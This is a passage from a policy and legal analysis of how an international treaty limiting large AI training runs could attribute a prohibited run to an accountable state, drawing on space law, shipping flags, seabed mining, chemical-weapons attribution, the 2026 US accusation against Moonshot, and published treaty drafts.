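
Enforcement is weaker. The Council did not define "appropriate" or "effective", and the committee it set up collects national reports but cannot punish anyone. Malaysia did not pass its Strategic Trade Act, which covers exports, transit and brokering, until 2010. That law is also the basis for Malaysia's permits for re-exporting American AI chips.

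### Four satellites that the United States had refused to license

In April 2017 Swarm Technologies, a Californian company, asked the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to license four small satellites called SpaceBees. The FCC refused in December (ARRL's *FCC Reaches $900,000 Settlement in Unauthorized Satellite Launch Case*, 2019). Gizmodo reported that the FCC was concerned the satellites were too small for the US tracking network to detect routinely. In January 2018 an Indian government rocket carried them into orbit anyway, from an island off the Indian coast (Los Angeles Times' *‘Move fast and break things,’ satellite edition*, 2018).

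The FCC learned of the launch only in March, according to In Compliance Magazine. The FCC (2018) recorded in its order that Swarm admitted the launch after the agency had found out, and that Swarm itself had identified some other unauthorised tests during the investigation.

Space law makes it easier to hold a state responsible for a private company than the general rules do. Under Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, states bear international responsibility for their "national activities" in space, whether a government agency or a private company carries them out. The "appropriate" state must authorise private activities and supervise them continuously. Holding the US responsible for the launch by Swarm, an American company, therefore doesn't require showing that the US government controlled Swarm or wanted the launch. Lawyers disagree about whether Article VI makes the private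 act the state's own or only imposes a demanding duty of supervision. The treaty also leaves "national" and "appropriate" undefined. That did not matter for Swarm, whose nationality was clear, but it would for a company registered in one country and run from another.

Separate rules govern liability for damage. The Liability Convention of 1972 defines a launching state as one that launches an object, procures its launch, or provides the territory or facility for it. India qualified because its space agency launched the SpaceBees from Indian territory. The United States probably did too, on the common reading that a state "procures" a launch when one of its companies buys it. If a satellite damages something on the ground or an aircraft in flight, the launching states are liable even if they took every precaution. For a collision in orbit, the claimant must prove fault.

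When two states launch an object jointly, the victim can claim full compensation from either. Had a SpaceBee caused damage on the ground, India might have had to pay all of it and then ask the United States for a contribution. The victim therefore does not have to divide the blame, and a host has a reason to check a foreign customer's licence before launch. That incentive did not prevent the SpaceBee launch, perhaps because such small satellites were unlikely to hurt anyone on the ground. States have rarely used the convention. The best-known claim is Canada's against the Soviet Union, which paid C$3 million after a nuclear-powered satellite came down in northern Canada in 1978.

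The SpaceBees caused no reported damage, so no state made a claim. The United States punished the company, Swarm, under US law. Swarm admitted the violations, paid $900,000 and accepted a five-year compliance plan and a duty to notify the FCC before launches. FCC commissioner Michael O'Rielly thought the penalty was probably too small to deter others, according to Via Satellite (2019). His concern was reasonable, since a fine of that size would add less than half a per cent to the $208 million cost of the training run in the worked case. The FCC's power over future licences may have mattered more than the fine, because Swarm could not build a satellite business without them.

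### Ships and their flags

A ship has the nationality of the state whose flag it flies, and on the high seas that state generally has exclusive authority over it. Many owners register their ships in countries such as Panama and Liberia, where they may have no other business, to save money or avoid stricter supervision. Critics call these registers flags of convenience.

The tanker *Erika*, which broke up off Brittany in December 1999, was registered in Malta, but most of the parties involved were based elsewhere. Its registered owner was a Maltese company owned by two Liberian companies. The ship's manager and the organisation that had certified it as seaworthy were Italian, and the crew was Indian. The French oil group Total had chartered the ship through a subsidiary. French courts convicted the owner's representative, the manager, the certifier and Total, in a case that took almost 13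 years. They did not decide whether Malta had supervised the ship properly.

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS) of 1982 requires a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag state but does not define one. In 1999 Guinea argued that the *Saiga*, a tanker from St Vincent and the Grenadines, lacked this link, so Guinea did not have to recognise its nationality. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) disagreed, holding that the requirement exists to make flag states carry out their duties and does not allow other states to challenge a registration. A state that suspects lax supervision can report it to the flag state, which must then investigate. A 1986 treaty would have set firmer conditions for registration, including on ownership or crew, but it never entered into force because too few states joined.

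Shipping law identifies an accountable state in nearly every case, but that state may have little ability or wish to control the ship. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) addressed part of this problem after seven West African states asked it in 2013 about illegal fishing by foreign boats in their waters. In April 2015, it advised by 18 votes to 2 that a boat's violation is not automatically attributable to the flag state, but that the flag state is liable if it failed in its own duty of due diligence. Owen (2016), in *The ITLOS Advisory Opinion in Case No. 21*, a briefing for the conservation group WWF, calls this duty an obligation of conduct, or best-efforts duty.

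Under the opinion, if a coastal state such as the Gambia reports a fishing boat to its flag state, the flag state must investigate, take any action needed to remedy the situation and tell the coastal state what it did. Mongabay's *Flag states can be held liable for violations of fishing vessels abroad* (2015) adds that the European Union could be liable for violations by a German-flagged boat, because Germany had transferred its fishing powers to the EU. However, the opinion covers only the waters of the West African states that asked for it.

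Under a later agreement on port controls, states can also refuse to let a foreign boat land its fish if they have evidence that it caught them illegally. This works even when the flag state does nothing, because a fishing boat has to bring its catch ashore to sell it.

### Seabed mining and its sponsors

Under UNCLOS, a company can mine the deep seabed only if a state has agreed to answer for supervising it. The convention places minerals beyond national waters under the International Seabed Authority, which gives contracts to miners. A private applicant needs sponsorship from its state of nationality and, if another state or that state's nationals effectively control the company, from that state as well. "Effective control" here means control of the company, whereas in the *Nicaragua* case it meant control of a particular operation.

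In practice, the Authority has generally accepted registration in the sponsoring state as enough, although this rule seems to prevent a foreign firm from hiding behind a local subsidiary. For example, Nauru alone sponsored Nauru Ocean Resources, even though the company has had foreign owners.

The rules on sponsors' liability became clearer after Nauru told the Authority that it did not have the money or technology to mine the seabed itself and could not afford the liabilities that a private partner might create. In response, the Authority put three general questions to the Seabed Disputes Chamber, a part of ITLOS. The Chamber answered them in *Responsibilities and obligations of States with respect to activities in the Area* (2011), an advisory opinion that is the leading statement of sponsors' obligations.

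The Chamber held that poor states must in general supervise as strictly as rich ones. Otherwise, companies from rich countries would set up subsidiaries in poor ones to get lighter rules, and sponsoring states "of convenience" would spread. A poor state's capabilities still affect some duties, such as how strictly it must guard against uncertain environmental risks.

The Chamber said that a sponsor must exercise due diligence. This requires laws and administrative measures, which may include active supervision, for as long as the mining contract lasts. The sponsor must keep them under review, since new scientific findings may make them inadequate. A contract between the government and the company is not enough, partly because other states may never see it. Riskier activities require more care. Sponsors also have duties of their own, such as helping the Authority to control mining, and having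 good laws does not excuse a breach of these duties.

If a company causes damage, its sponsor does not automatically pay. Suppose a mining company does $500 million of damage, pays $100 million and goes bankrupt. The Chamber's reasoning leads to three possible results:

- If the sponsor had suitable laws and enforced them, it owes nothing, and $400 million of damage goes unpaid.
- A sponsor that neglected its duties also owes no compensation if nobody can prove that its neglect caused the damage. Its neglect is still a breach, which a court could declare.
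- If the neglect did cause the damage, the sponsor is liable for what the company has not paid. Where a company has several sponsors, the victim can claim all of it from any one of them, unless the Authority has made a different rule.

Some states had argued that a sponsor should cover whatever its company could not pay. The Chamber rejected this because the convention makes sponsors liable only for their own failures, and general international law has no settled rule that a state must pay for harm when it has done nothing wrong. It suggested instead that the Authority set up a trust fund to cover the unpaid damage. The gap in liability is deliberate, since a sponsor with unlimited liability might refuse to sponsor anyone, as Nauru feared. But under the present rule, victims bear the loss when the company at fault is bankrupt and no one else has done anything wrong.

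### Mining under US law alone

Since early 2025 The Metals Company, a Canadian firm that owns both Nauru Ocean Resources and a similar company sponsored by Tonga, has tried to mine without going through this system. It turned to US law while negotiations over the Authority's mining code were stalled, as Investing News Network's *NOAA Approves TMC's Second Deep-Sea Mining License* (2026) explains. The United States has never joined UNCLOS. It maintains that mining in international waters is a freedom of the high seas and that a 1980 law lets it license its own citizens to do so.

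The Metals Company's American subsidiary applied to the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration in April 2025. In January 2026 it enlarged its proposed mining area in the Pacific from about 25,000 to 65,000 square kilometres, according to the company's *TMC USA Files First Consolidated Deep-Seabed Mining Application* (2026). The new application uses data from NORI-D and TOML-F, areas that the International Seabed Authority had allotted to the companies sponsored by Nauru and Tonga. The group could therefore use research done under international contracts to support an application under US law.

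In 2025 the Authority's head objected that mining outside its system would breach international law, and its council ordered a check on whether contractors were meeting their obligations. Parties to UNCLOS must not recognise mining rights acquired outside the convention. The United States replies that it never joined the treaty and so is not bound by it. In September 2026 conservation groups sued NOAA for certifying one of the company's exploration applications, alleging that the agency had not published the documents that US law requires (Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026). On 9 November the company said it expected NOAA to decide on its licence and permit by mid-December (Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026).

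It is unclear which state would be responsible under UNCLOS if the American subsidiary caused damage. The United States is not a party. Nauru and Tonga are parties, but they sponsored different companies. Other states could still ask whether those companies helped with the American application. Canada is also a party, and the parent company is Canadian. But in 2011 the Chamber read the relevant duties as applying to *sponsoring* states, reasoning that a company could not mine without a sponsor. Canada could argue that it sponsored nobody. A sponsorship rule for training runs would have the same weakness if a state outside the agreement licensed the run.

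### Where the comparison with computing fails

In three of these systems, a state has to register the ship, license the satellite or sponsor the mining company before the activity starts. A sponsored company's exploration contract then lasts 15 years. In the worked case, State D approved a building and a power connection but had no reason to approve the computing job that ran inside. The cloud company could give the data centre's 40,000 chips to a new customer within hours, without moving them.

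Frequent changes of customer matter less for very large runs than this suggests, because the developer in the worked case needs the chips for more than 72 days to break the limit. A developer that moves its run between data centres is a harder problem. To resume training elsewhere, it needs a saved copy of the model and some working data. For a trillion-parameter model, these might total 16 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit connection can transfer in under four hours. The developer could use five data centres in turn, for about 22 days each, and each host would see only a customer that left after 3 × 10^25 FLOP. A shipowner can also change a ship's flag, but the ship keeps its identification number.

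Goods also leave evidence that computing does not. Italian officials had found Scope's boxes on a ship, so the Malaysian police could connect the company to the Libyan order without Tinner's hard disk. Fish and minerals have to reach a port, where an inspector can examine them. But the weights from a training run can go from D to A without passing through any port or customs post.

The compensation rules also fit AI training runs poorly. Launching states and seabed sponsors pay only if there is damage, and a prohibited run may not have caused any. A duty to get permission first is more useful when there is no damage, because the FCC could penalise Swarm for an unlicensed launch without waiting for a collision.

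## How verifiers would weigh the evidence and who would decide

Suppose inspectors in the worked case have scheduler logs from State D, invoices from the cloud company in C and an edited configuration file from the parent's servers in A. The developer calls the file a forgery, and A's government denies giving any order. How sure the verifier has to be depends on what it wants to do next, and inspecting a building requires much less proof than announcing that A broke a treaty.

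### Standards of proof

Suspicion can be enough to trigger an inspection. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can request a "challenge inspection" in another member's territory, and it goes ahead unless three-quarters of the 41 states on the executive council vote within 12 hours to stop it. The nuclear test-ban treaty, which is not in force, would require at least 30 of the 51 states on its council to approve an inspection. The chemical rule is faster, but no state has ever used it. One likely reason is that a request amounts to a public accusation, which will embarrass the accuser if inspectors find nothing. Routine random visits to large data centres would avoid that problem.

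Investigators often make a finding public if there are **reasonable grounds to believe** it. This standard requires enough reliable information for a careful person to reach the same conclusion, but investigators need not rule out every other explanation. UN commissions of inquiry use this standard, though lawyers have never agreed on what percentage probability it requires.

In the Bosnia Genocide case, the International Court of Justice (ICJ) required "fully conclusive" evidence both for charges of exceptional gravity and for attributing such acts to a state. For the claim that Yugoslavia had failed to prevent the genocide, it required a high level of certainty appropriate to the seriousness of the allegation. The Court has not said which standard would apply to a prohibited training run. States would presumably ban such runs because they think them extremely dangerous, and an accused state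 could cite that danger to argue for the strictest standard. An agreement banning these runs should therefore specify its own standard of proof.

A claimant often can't get direct proof because the other state holds it. In *Corfu Channel*, the United Kingdom needed evidence of what Albania knew about the mines, and that evidence was in Albania. The Court held that a claimant may rely more freely on inferences and circumstantial evidence when another state has exclusive control of the territory. Such evidence has special weight if a series of facts leads logically to a single conclusion. This doesn't lower the standard of proof, because the inference must still leave no room for reasonable doubt. Albania had kept a close watch on the strait, and experts who visited the coast for the Court concluded that its lookouts would have noticed anyone laying mines.

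The inference might work against D much as it did against Albania if D's officials had received reports showing one job running for 60 days. A claim that State A *ordered* the run is harder to prove this way. State A controls access to the parent's offices and the ministry's files, so a tribunal could consider circumstantial evidence, such as a meeting with officials two days before the developer extended the run. But the developer may have extended the run to get a better product, and as long as that explanation fits equally well, the facts do not lead to a single conclusion.

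A's refusal to hand over its record of the meeting may not help the claimant much either. In *Corfu Channel*, the United Kingdom withheld naval orders, citing secrecy, and the Court drew no conclusion from the refusal.

### Adding up the findings

Investigators can combine evidence by estimating how much more likely each finding would be if the accusation were true than if it were false. This number is the finding's *likelihood ratio*. They start with the odds they would give the accusation before seeing the findings, then multiply those odds by each ratio in turn.

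All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a verifier starts with odds of 1 to 4, or 20 per cent, that State A directed the run. It then makes three independent findings:

- A ministry paid the parent company during the run (ratio 3).
- A foreign intelligence service reports that an official discussed the run's size (ratio 2).
- A former manager testifies that the ministry set the amount of training data (ratio 4).

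The new odds are (1 ÷ 4) × 3 × 2 × 4 = 6, or 6 to 1, about 86 per cent. If the intelligence service got its information from the same manager, its report adds nothing, and the odds are (1 ÷ 4) × 3 × 4 = 3, or 3 to 1, which is 75 per cent. A verifier has to be able to ask where an intelligence report came from to tell which figure is right.

The result also depends on the starting odds. With the same three findings, an analyst who began at 1 to 19 would end at 24 to 19, or about 56 per cent. States friendly to A would argue for low starting odds and its rivals for high ones, and no data on past training runs could settle the argument. Nor can any experiment supply the ratio for a manager's testimony. The arithmetic still helps verifiers check whether two pieces of evidence are really one and see how far they are from near-certainty. If the starting odds were 1 to 4, reaching 99 to 1 would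 require findings with a combined ratio of 396, and these three have a combined ratio of 24.

A **false trail** can make a finding look stronger than it is. In February 2018, malicious software disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea. Part of the file closely matched software researchers had linked to North Korea, but analysts at the security company Kaspersky found that someone had forged that part. In 2020, the United States charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack.

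Someone who wanted to blame A for a training run could plant a configuration file on the parent's servers or tell staff to log in during A's office hours. Verifiers have to allow for this when they estimate the likelihood ratio. Suppose they would have a 60 per cent chance of finding such a file if A's company directed the run, and a 5 per cent chance of finding it there innocently if another company did. The ratio is 12. If the possibility that a rival planted the file raises the second figure to 20 per cent, the ratio falls to 3. The ratio should fall less for evidence that is expensive to fake. Few people would pay $208 million for computing through A's banks just to incriminate A, though a hostile government might.

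### When one government makes the accusation

Governments already blame one another publicly for cyberattacks, usually on the basis of secret intelligence. In December 2014 the FBI accused North Korea of an attack on Sony Pictures, 25 days after it came to light. It cited internet addresses with known North Korean connections and similarities in the code, and said it was withholding other evidence to protect its sources. Some security researchers were not convinced. In 2018 US prosecutors released a 179-page complaint with far more detail, including email accounts that linked the attack to other attacks. The accusation looks much stronger now, but outsiders waited almost four years for evidence they could check.

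No court has to approve an accusation against a state. The British attorney general said in 2018 that a state has no legal obligation to publish the information behind its accusation. In a non-binding 2015 report, government experts at the UN agreed that states should substantiate accusations of wrongful cyber activity, and that tracing an attack to a country's territory may not be enough to attribute it to that country.

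States often have good reason to keep their evidence secret. If A learned that a rival had read the developer's messages, it would close the leak and might imprison the person responsible. But secrecy leaves the accused with little evidence to respond to. In 2008 the IAEA reported that it was not allowed to give Iran copies of much of the material that other states had supplied about alleged nuclear weapons work. Iran called the material forged and complained that it could not respond properly to documents it did not have.

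A compromise is to show the secret evidence to a neutral body. In early 2003 the United States gave the IAEA documents that appeared to show an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger. The agency checked them against other official papers and within weeks told the Security Council that they were not authentic. Verifiers can also treat a secret report purely as a lead. If it identifies the right data centre, inspectors can gather evidence there that they can publish, and nobody has to reveal the report's source.

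### The White House accusation against Moonshot

Kratsios, the White House science adviser, made his accusation against Moonshot in a post on X on 22 July 2026, six days after Moonshot launched its Kimi K3 model. The Tribune's *Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop K3* reports two separate hardware claims, that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and that it had accessed GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". Kratsios stated the access as fact and used "likely" only for its purpose.

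He did not identify the data centre, its owner, the number of chips, the dates or the model. Some press coverage went further. Stan (2026), in *White House*, reported that he had accused Moonshot of breaking export controls to build Kimi K3, but in the post he linked K3 only to distillation (training one model on another's answers) of Anthropic's Fable.

Kratsios published no evidence (Exame, 2026), but outsiders found some about distillation. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* describes an analysis by Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, in which K3 identified itself as Anthropic's Claude in a significant share of its answers. Other experts doubted that Fable could have been the main source of K3's abilities, because the two launched so close together (Hamit, 2026). Neither point helps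 show where Moonshot's chips were. In December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee was still referring to "reports" of remote access in Thailand, Singapore and Malaysia (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

None of the replies dealt directly with the Thai servers:

- **Moonshot** had not responded publicly by 23 July, according to Hamit. One of its managers had already denied that K3 was a distilled copy (the Taiwanese outlet 聯合新聞網's *美點名「月之暗面」竊取技術 指控「蒸餾」Anthropic資料*), but his denial was not about chips.
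- **China's** embassy in Washington called the comments "entirely unfounded" and said that China respects intellectual property, according to AsiaOne's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable*.
- **Thailand** does not appear to have answered in public. In November its vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, promised to scrutinise data centres that import advanced chips and to act against any that re-export them (The Thaiger's *Nvidia pauses AI server shipments to Thailand over US export rule*). That would not stop a Chinese company from using chips that stay in Thailand.
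- **Nvidia** did not immediately comment. It had earlier denied that a loophole let companies ship advanced chips to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese firms, as 段, in *Kimi K3太強引來調查！白宮控月之暗面違規使用輝達GB300晶片*, reported. In December its chief executive, Jensen Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, told senators he believed that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them to China. That is a statement about what Nvidia believed, and it concerns diversion, not rental.

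Moonshot's silence is weak evidence. The US Treasury secretary was threatening sanctions that week, so the company's lawyers may well have advised it to say nothing.

Moonshot may also have used the Thai chips to run finished models for its customers, which a treaty on training would not prohibit. Demand for K3 was so high that the company temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers. UA.News' *Moonshot AI sought access to Nvidia Blackwell chips in Europe* reports that the company later discussed renting clusters of 8,000 or more Blackwell chips there, and that two of CNBC's sources said these were for serving users, while one knew of interest in training. Even if Kratsios was right about the facts, Moonshot may not have broken US rules, because the legality of such rentals is disputed.

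A neutral verifier would start by asking the United States for the data centre's name, in confidence if necessary. It would then need Thailand's permission to inspect the site and copy the customer contract, payment records and scheduler logs. It would have to find out how much computing the customer used, since a few hundred chips running for a month would fall far short of a limit of 10^26 FLOP. It would also need evidence linking those chips to a particular model, such as a snapshot of the weights. The hardware traces in K3's published weights are consistent with GB300 chips but don't show that the chips were in Thailand.

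A serial number may not be enough to identify who bought the chips. Engadget's *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center* reports that Bloomberg found the serial number of a GB300 rack in a Shanghai company's loan documents and looked it up in a public warranty database. The database listed Gigabyte as the manufacturer, but Gigabyte declined to name the original buyer. A verifier would need the power to demand that name.

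Another set of loan documents shows why verifiers should compare records from both sides of a deal. Stan (2026), in *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*, reports Bloomberg's finding that Moonshot had apparently agreed in August to rent 32 servers in the Chinese city of Qingyang for 432 million yuan, or about $65 million. The owner, a Beijing company that describes itself as a drone distributor, had used the contract as security for a loan. Moonshot disputes the documents and says it has no business relationship with the owner. After Bloomberg asked for comment, Moonshot's name was removed from the records, which could have been the correction of a mistake or the removal of evidence. Records of bank transfers from Moonshot would help establish whether the contract was genuine. Even if it was, it covers B300 chips in China and is not evidence about GB300s in Thailand.

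The July statement would justify asking Thailand for an inspection. It does not give an outsider reasonable grounds to believe that a training run took place there, although the White House may hold evidence that would. Kratsios did not claim that China's or Thailand's government had ordered or approved anything, so the statement provides no basis for legally attributing a run to either state.

### Experts who may not name anyone

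An international technical body can publish more of its evidence than an intelligence service, but states often forbid it to name a culprit. After rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin hit the Ghouta suburbs of Damascus in August 2013, UN inspectors had a mandate to establish only whether chemical weapons had been used, not who had used them. Twenty-six days after the attack, they reported that chemical weapons had been used on a relatively large scale, and published the directions from which two of the rockets had come.

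Human Rights Watch and The New York Times extended those lines on a map and found that they crossed at a Syrian military base about 9 km away. Rocket experts later calculated that the main type of rocket used could fly only about 2 or 3 km. The Syrian government may still have been responsible, and most Western governments were sure that it was, but the map was poor proof. The inspectors might have caught the problem if their mandate had allowed them to investigate who was responsible.

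Such mandates do have an advantage, because a host is more likely to admit inspectors who cannot accuse it. In the worked case, D might readily let a technical body confirm the size of the run if the body could not blame D in its report.

But it is harder to establish the facts without assigning blame in computing than in chemistry, because the scheduler log that proves the size of the run also contains the customer's account name. If the body published the name, the public would blame the subsidiary in B without any investigation of who controlled it. The body could instead give the name to states confidentially, but they would probably leak it.

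### The chemical weapons team that can name culprits

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has investigated both whether chemical weapons were used in Syria and who used them. Its Fact-Finding Mission, set up in 2014, handled the first question. A separate joint body with the UN named those responsible until Russia vetoed its renewal in late 2017. In June 2018 the OPCW's members voted by 82 to 24 to have its own staff identify the perpetrators, a task given to the Investigation and Identification Team. The team covers only Syria and only cases in which the Fact-Finding Mission has found use or likely use.

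The team's standard of proof is "reasonable grounds to believe." For its report on Douma, where an attack in April 2018 killed 43 people, it considered 70 environmental and medical samples, 66 witness statements, satellite images and computer models of how the gas spread. It found reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped two cylinders of chlorine on apartment buildings. In earlier reports, it blamed the air force for three attacks on Ltamenah in March 2017 and one on Saraqib in February 2018. In 2024 it also attributed a mustard gas attack on the town of Marea to the Islamic State group.

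Russia, Syria and several other states say the team is unlawful because the convention gives the OPCW's staff no power to assign blame. They argue that this power could be added only by amendment, not by a majority vote, and that the matter belongs to the Security Council. Supporters reply that the convention makes its members responsible for promoting compliance, which includes knowing who used a weapon. Russia's position would also have let it veto any finding in the Council. An AI agreement could avoid this dispute by including the power to assign blame in the treaty from the start.

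The critics' other objections concern the evidence. Syria refused the team access, and some samples came from local groups opposed to the government, with no inspectors watching the collection. For Ltamenah, the team relied partly on impurities in the sarin, which matched those expected from Syria's own production method and would have been hard for anyone else to imitate. The dispute over Douma was more bitter. A leaked assessment by an OPCW engineer suggested that the cylinders had more likely been placed by hand. The team examined that theory with outside specialists and rejected it, but Russia still cites the leak. A compute verifier should publish dissenting internal assessments and its reasons for rejecting them, because they will probably leak anyway.

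The members and courts, not the team, decide whether a state has violated the convention or a person is guilty of a crime. In April 2021, a year after the Ltamenah report, the members voted 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's right to vote in the organisation.

This model suits an AI agreement well, but linking a private company's actions to a state takes more evidence than linking an air force's. The team attributed the Ltamenah attacks to the Syrian state without establishing who had given the orders, because an air force is part of the state. A similar team might find reasonable grounds to believe that a private parent company in A had directed a training run, but it would still need separate evidence that A's government had instructed the company or failed to restrain it.

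### Wrongful blame and delay

| Event | Who made the finding | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Sony Pictures attack, 2014 | FBI | 25 days |
| Ghouta, 2013 | UN inspectors, naming nobody | 26 days |
| NotPetya cyberattack, 2017 | UK and US governments, blaming Russia | About 8 months |
| Corfu Channel mines, 1946 | ICJ | About 2½ years |
| Ltamenah, 2017 | OPCW team | About 3 years |
| Douma, 2018 | OPCW team | Almost 5 years |
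| Srebrenica, 1995 | ICJ | Over 11 years |

The run in the worked case takes about 108 days and breaks the limit after 72. Only the two fastest findings in the table would have arrived in time to stop it, and neither came from a body that could both publish its evidence and name a state. The OPCW team took so long at Ltamenah partly because it was created two years after the attacks. A permanent team with trained staff and access rights would be faster, but probably not fast enough to prove within 72 days who controlled a chain of companies.

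The verifier can order a pause in a run before anyone knows who is responsible. If the pause is a mistake, the owner loses computing time. At $2 per chip-hour, leaving 40,000 chips idle for five days costs about $9.6 million, which could be refunded under the agreement. A false accusation against a state is much harder to undo, because sanctions or retaliation may already have followed.

The required certainty should depend on these harms. If *F* is the harm from acting wrongly and *M* is the harm from failing to act when the suspicion is correct, acting is worthwhile when the probability that the suspicion is correct exceeds *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*). If, again with invented figures, missing a prohibited run is 19 times as bad as pausing a lawful one, the verifier should order a pause at any probability above 5 per cent. If falsely blaming A is nine times as bad as failing to blame it when it is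 guilty, the verifier should not name A below 90 per cent, so the 86 per cent in the earlier example would not be enough.

Nvidia similarly acted on suspicion when it stopped selling to Megaspeed, although its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said it had no proof of smuggling. Huang told senators that Megaspeed had obstructed some of Nvidia's checks on its chips, giving the impression that "they didn't want us to look at all the boxes", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Jensen Huang Faced Bruising Questions Over Affairs, Chip Smuggling* (2026). Nvidia could resume sales if the suspicion proved wrong.

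Courts can also act quickly if they do not have to decide who is to blame. The ICJ can order temporary measures when the claimant's rights are plausible and waiting could cause irreparable harm. In 1999, one day after Germany applied, it told the United States to try to delay the execution of Walter LaGrand, a German citizen. Arizona executed him that same day. A similar order to pause a training run would work only if the government in D were willing to disconnect the chips.

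Once a run is over, investigators no longer need to hurry to stop it, so they can apply the higher standard of proof. They should still copy the logs and interview the staff immediately. If they begin on day 60, before there is a breach to hide, they can also find out who has the authority to extend the run.

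## Rules that would name an accountable state for every run

If investigators prove who did what in the worked case but find no evidence that any government ordered or approved the run, all five governments can still deny responsibility with statements that may all be true. State A can say that the run was abroad, B that its subsidiary is a shell, C that its company only leased out chips, D that it could not see the workload, and E that its residents only worked remotely.

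### Which denials hold

All five denials hold if the agreement only forbids states to *conduct* large runs, but other wordings defeat some of them. The most detailed draft of a ban comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that expects superhuman AI built with present methods to cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would require each state to ban "any entity within its jurisdiction" from conducting runs above a limit.

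| Denial | Ban on permitting runs on a state's territory | Duty to prevent runs by its nationals and companies | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: the run was abroad | Holds | Fails | Probably fails, because the parent is in A |
| B: the subsidiary is a shell | Holds | Weak, because a shell is still B's company | Weak, for the same reason |
| C: the company only leased chips | Holds | Holds, unless leasing counts as conducting | Holds, unless leasing counts as conducting |
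| D: it could not see the workload | Fails if D should have known | Holds | Fails |
| E: residents worked remotely | Holds, unless remote work is part of the run | Depends on their nationality and role | Unclear whether a researcher "conducts" a run |

The draft defines twenty terms but not "jurisdiction". A state normally has legal authority over its territory and can also make laws for its nationals and companies abroad, though its police cannot act there without permission. On that wide reading, the parent company is within A's jurisdiction wherever its chips are. A would argue that jurisdiction means little more than territory. Article I weakens that argument because it covers development within states' "borders and jurisdictions", which suggests that the two differ. Neither article mentions nationals abroad, and one added sentence could settle the point. An earlier version, *Article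 IV* on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same ambiguous phrase.

D's denial fails because Article VII imposes a separate duty. Data centres must accept continuous checks on how they use their chips, and must switch the chips off if inspectors cannot tell what the chips are doing. If D could not see the workload, D should have stopped it.

### What the published proposals provide

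The MIRI draft would catch the worked case well before day 72. Its limit is 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the limit in the worked case, and 40,000 chips would pass it in about 17 hours. Before a run starts, states must also report it if it will exceed 10^22 FLOP, a level the cluster would reach in about ten minutes. The report must include the code, the data and an estimate of the total computing. American and Chinese inspectors at the training facility must then approve the run in writing.

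The United States and China would at first be the only members of the draft's executive council, which decides by consensus. If A were one of them, it could block a finding against itself, because no clause removes an accused member's vote. The other member could still act on its own evidence. Scher and colleagues published a version of the draft in conference proceedings in July 2026.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) is an earlier and simpler draft. States would agree not to develop AI systems above a "Moratorium Threshold" and to regulate systems above a second, "Danger" threshold. The draft defines a whistleblower in terms of territory, as someone who reports dangerous work to the state "within whose borders" it happens or to a trusted international agency. A researcher in E would have to decide whether that state was D, where the chips were, or E itself.

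In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Trager, Harack and colleagues propose certifying "state jurisdictions (not firms or AI projects)". A new International AI Organization would check whether a country's AI regulation met common standards. Certified states would ban imports of goods that incorporate AI from uncertified states, and could stop exporting AI chips to them. In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest that a few major countries could begin.

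Harack (2024) describes a stronger version in the slides *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification*. To get a certificate, a country would first have to write the trade bans into its own law. Sanctions usually fail when governments cannot agree to impose them, but these bans would apply automatically unless governments agreed to avoid them. Harack also lists not needing a treaty as an advantage.

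In the worked case, the organisation could withdraw D's certificate for failing to inspect data centres, or A's for failing to regulate its companies' training abroad, without deciding whose run it was. But to enforce the import ban, customs officials would have to decide which jurisdiction the model comes from if the developer trains it in D under a contract signed in B and then sells it from A. Withdrawing a certificate would also hurt every other AI company in the country. And the scheme covers only civilian AI, so a run by A's defence ministry would fall outside it.

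### Five ways to allocate responsibility

The MIRI and Trager proposals do not say which state answers first when several are involved. Drafters could choose from at least five rules.

| Rule | Who answers in the worked case | Main evidence | Whom it could wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The host state answers | D | Chip counts, power records, scheduler logs | A poor host that the developer deceived |
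| The home state answers | A | Ownership records, guarantees, spending approvals | A state whose company hid the run from it |
| Every state with a substantial part answers | A, C and D, and perhaps E | Chip register, payments, staff lists | C and E, which had little chance of noticing |
| A state accepts responsibility in advance | The sponsor; with no sponsor, D for letting the run start | A signed certificate | Developers that no state will sponsor |
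| Chip-supplying states cut off operators that hide their users | None of the five, unless one supplies chips | A refusal to name users | The operator's other customers |

#### The host state

This rule is strongest if D is responsible for any prohibited run on its territory, even if it didn't know about the run. The verifier then needs to prove only where the run took place and how large it was, and D has a reason to hire inspectors and turn away customers it cannot check. D can also end the run faster than any other state, by cutting the power.

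But the developer still chooses the host, and will look for one with few inspectors. It can also split the run among several hosts. MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's paper warns that monitoring large data centres encourages cheats to spread their runs over smaller ones. If five hosts each had a fifth of the run, each would be held responsible for a breach that it could not have detected alone. A would face no penalty, even though its company would have the model.

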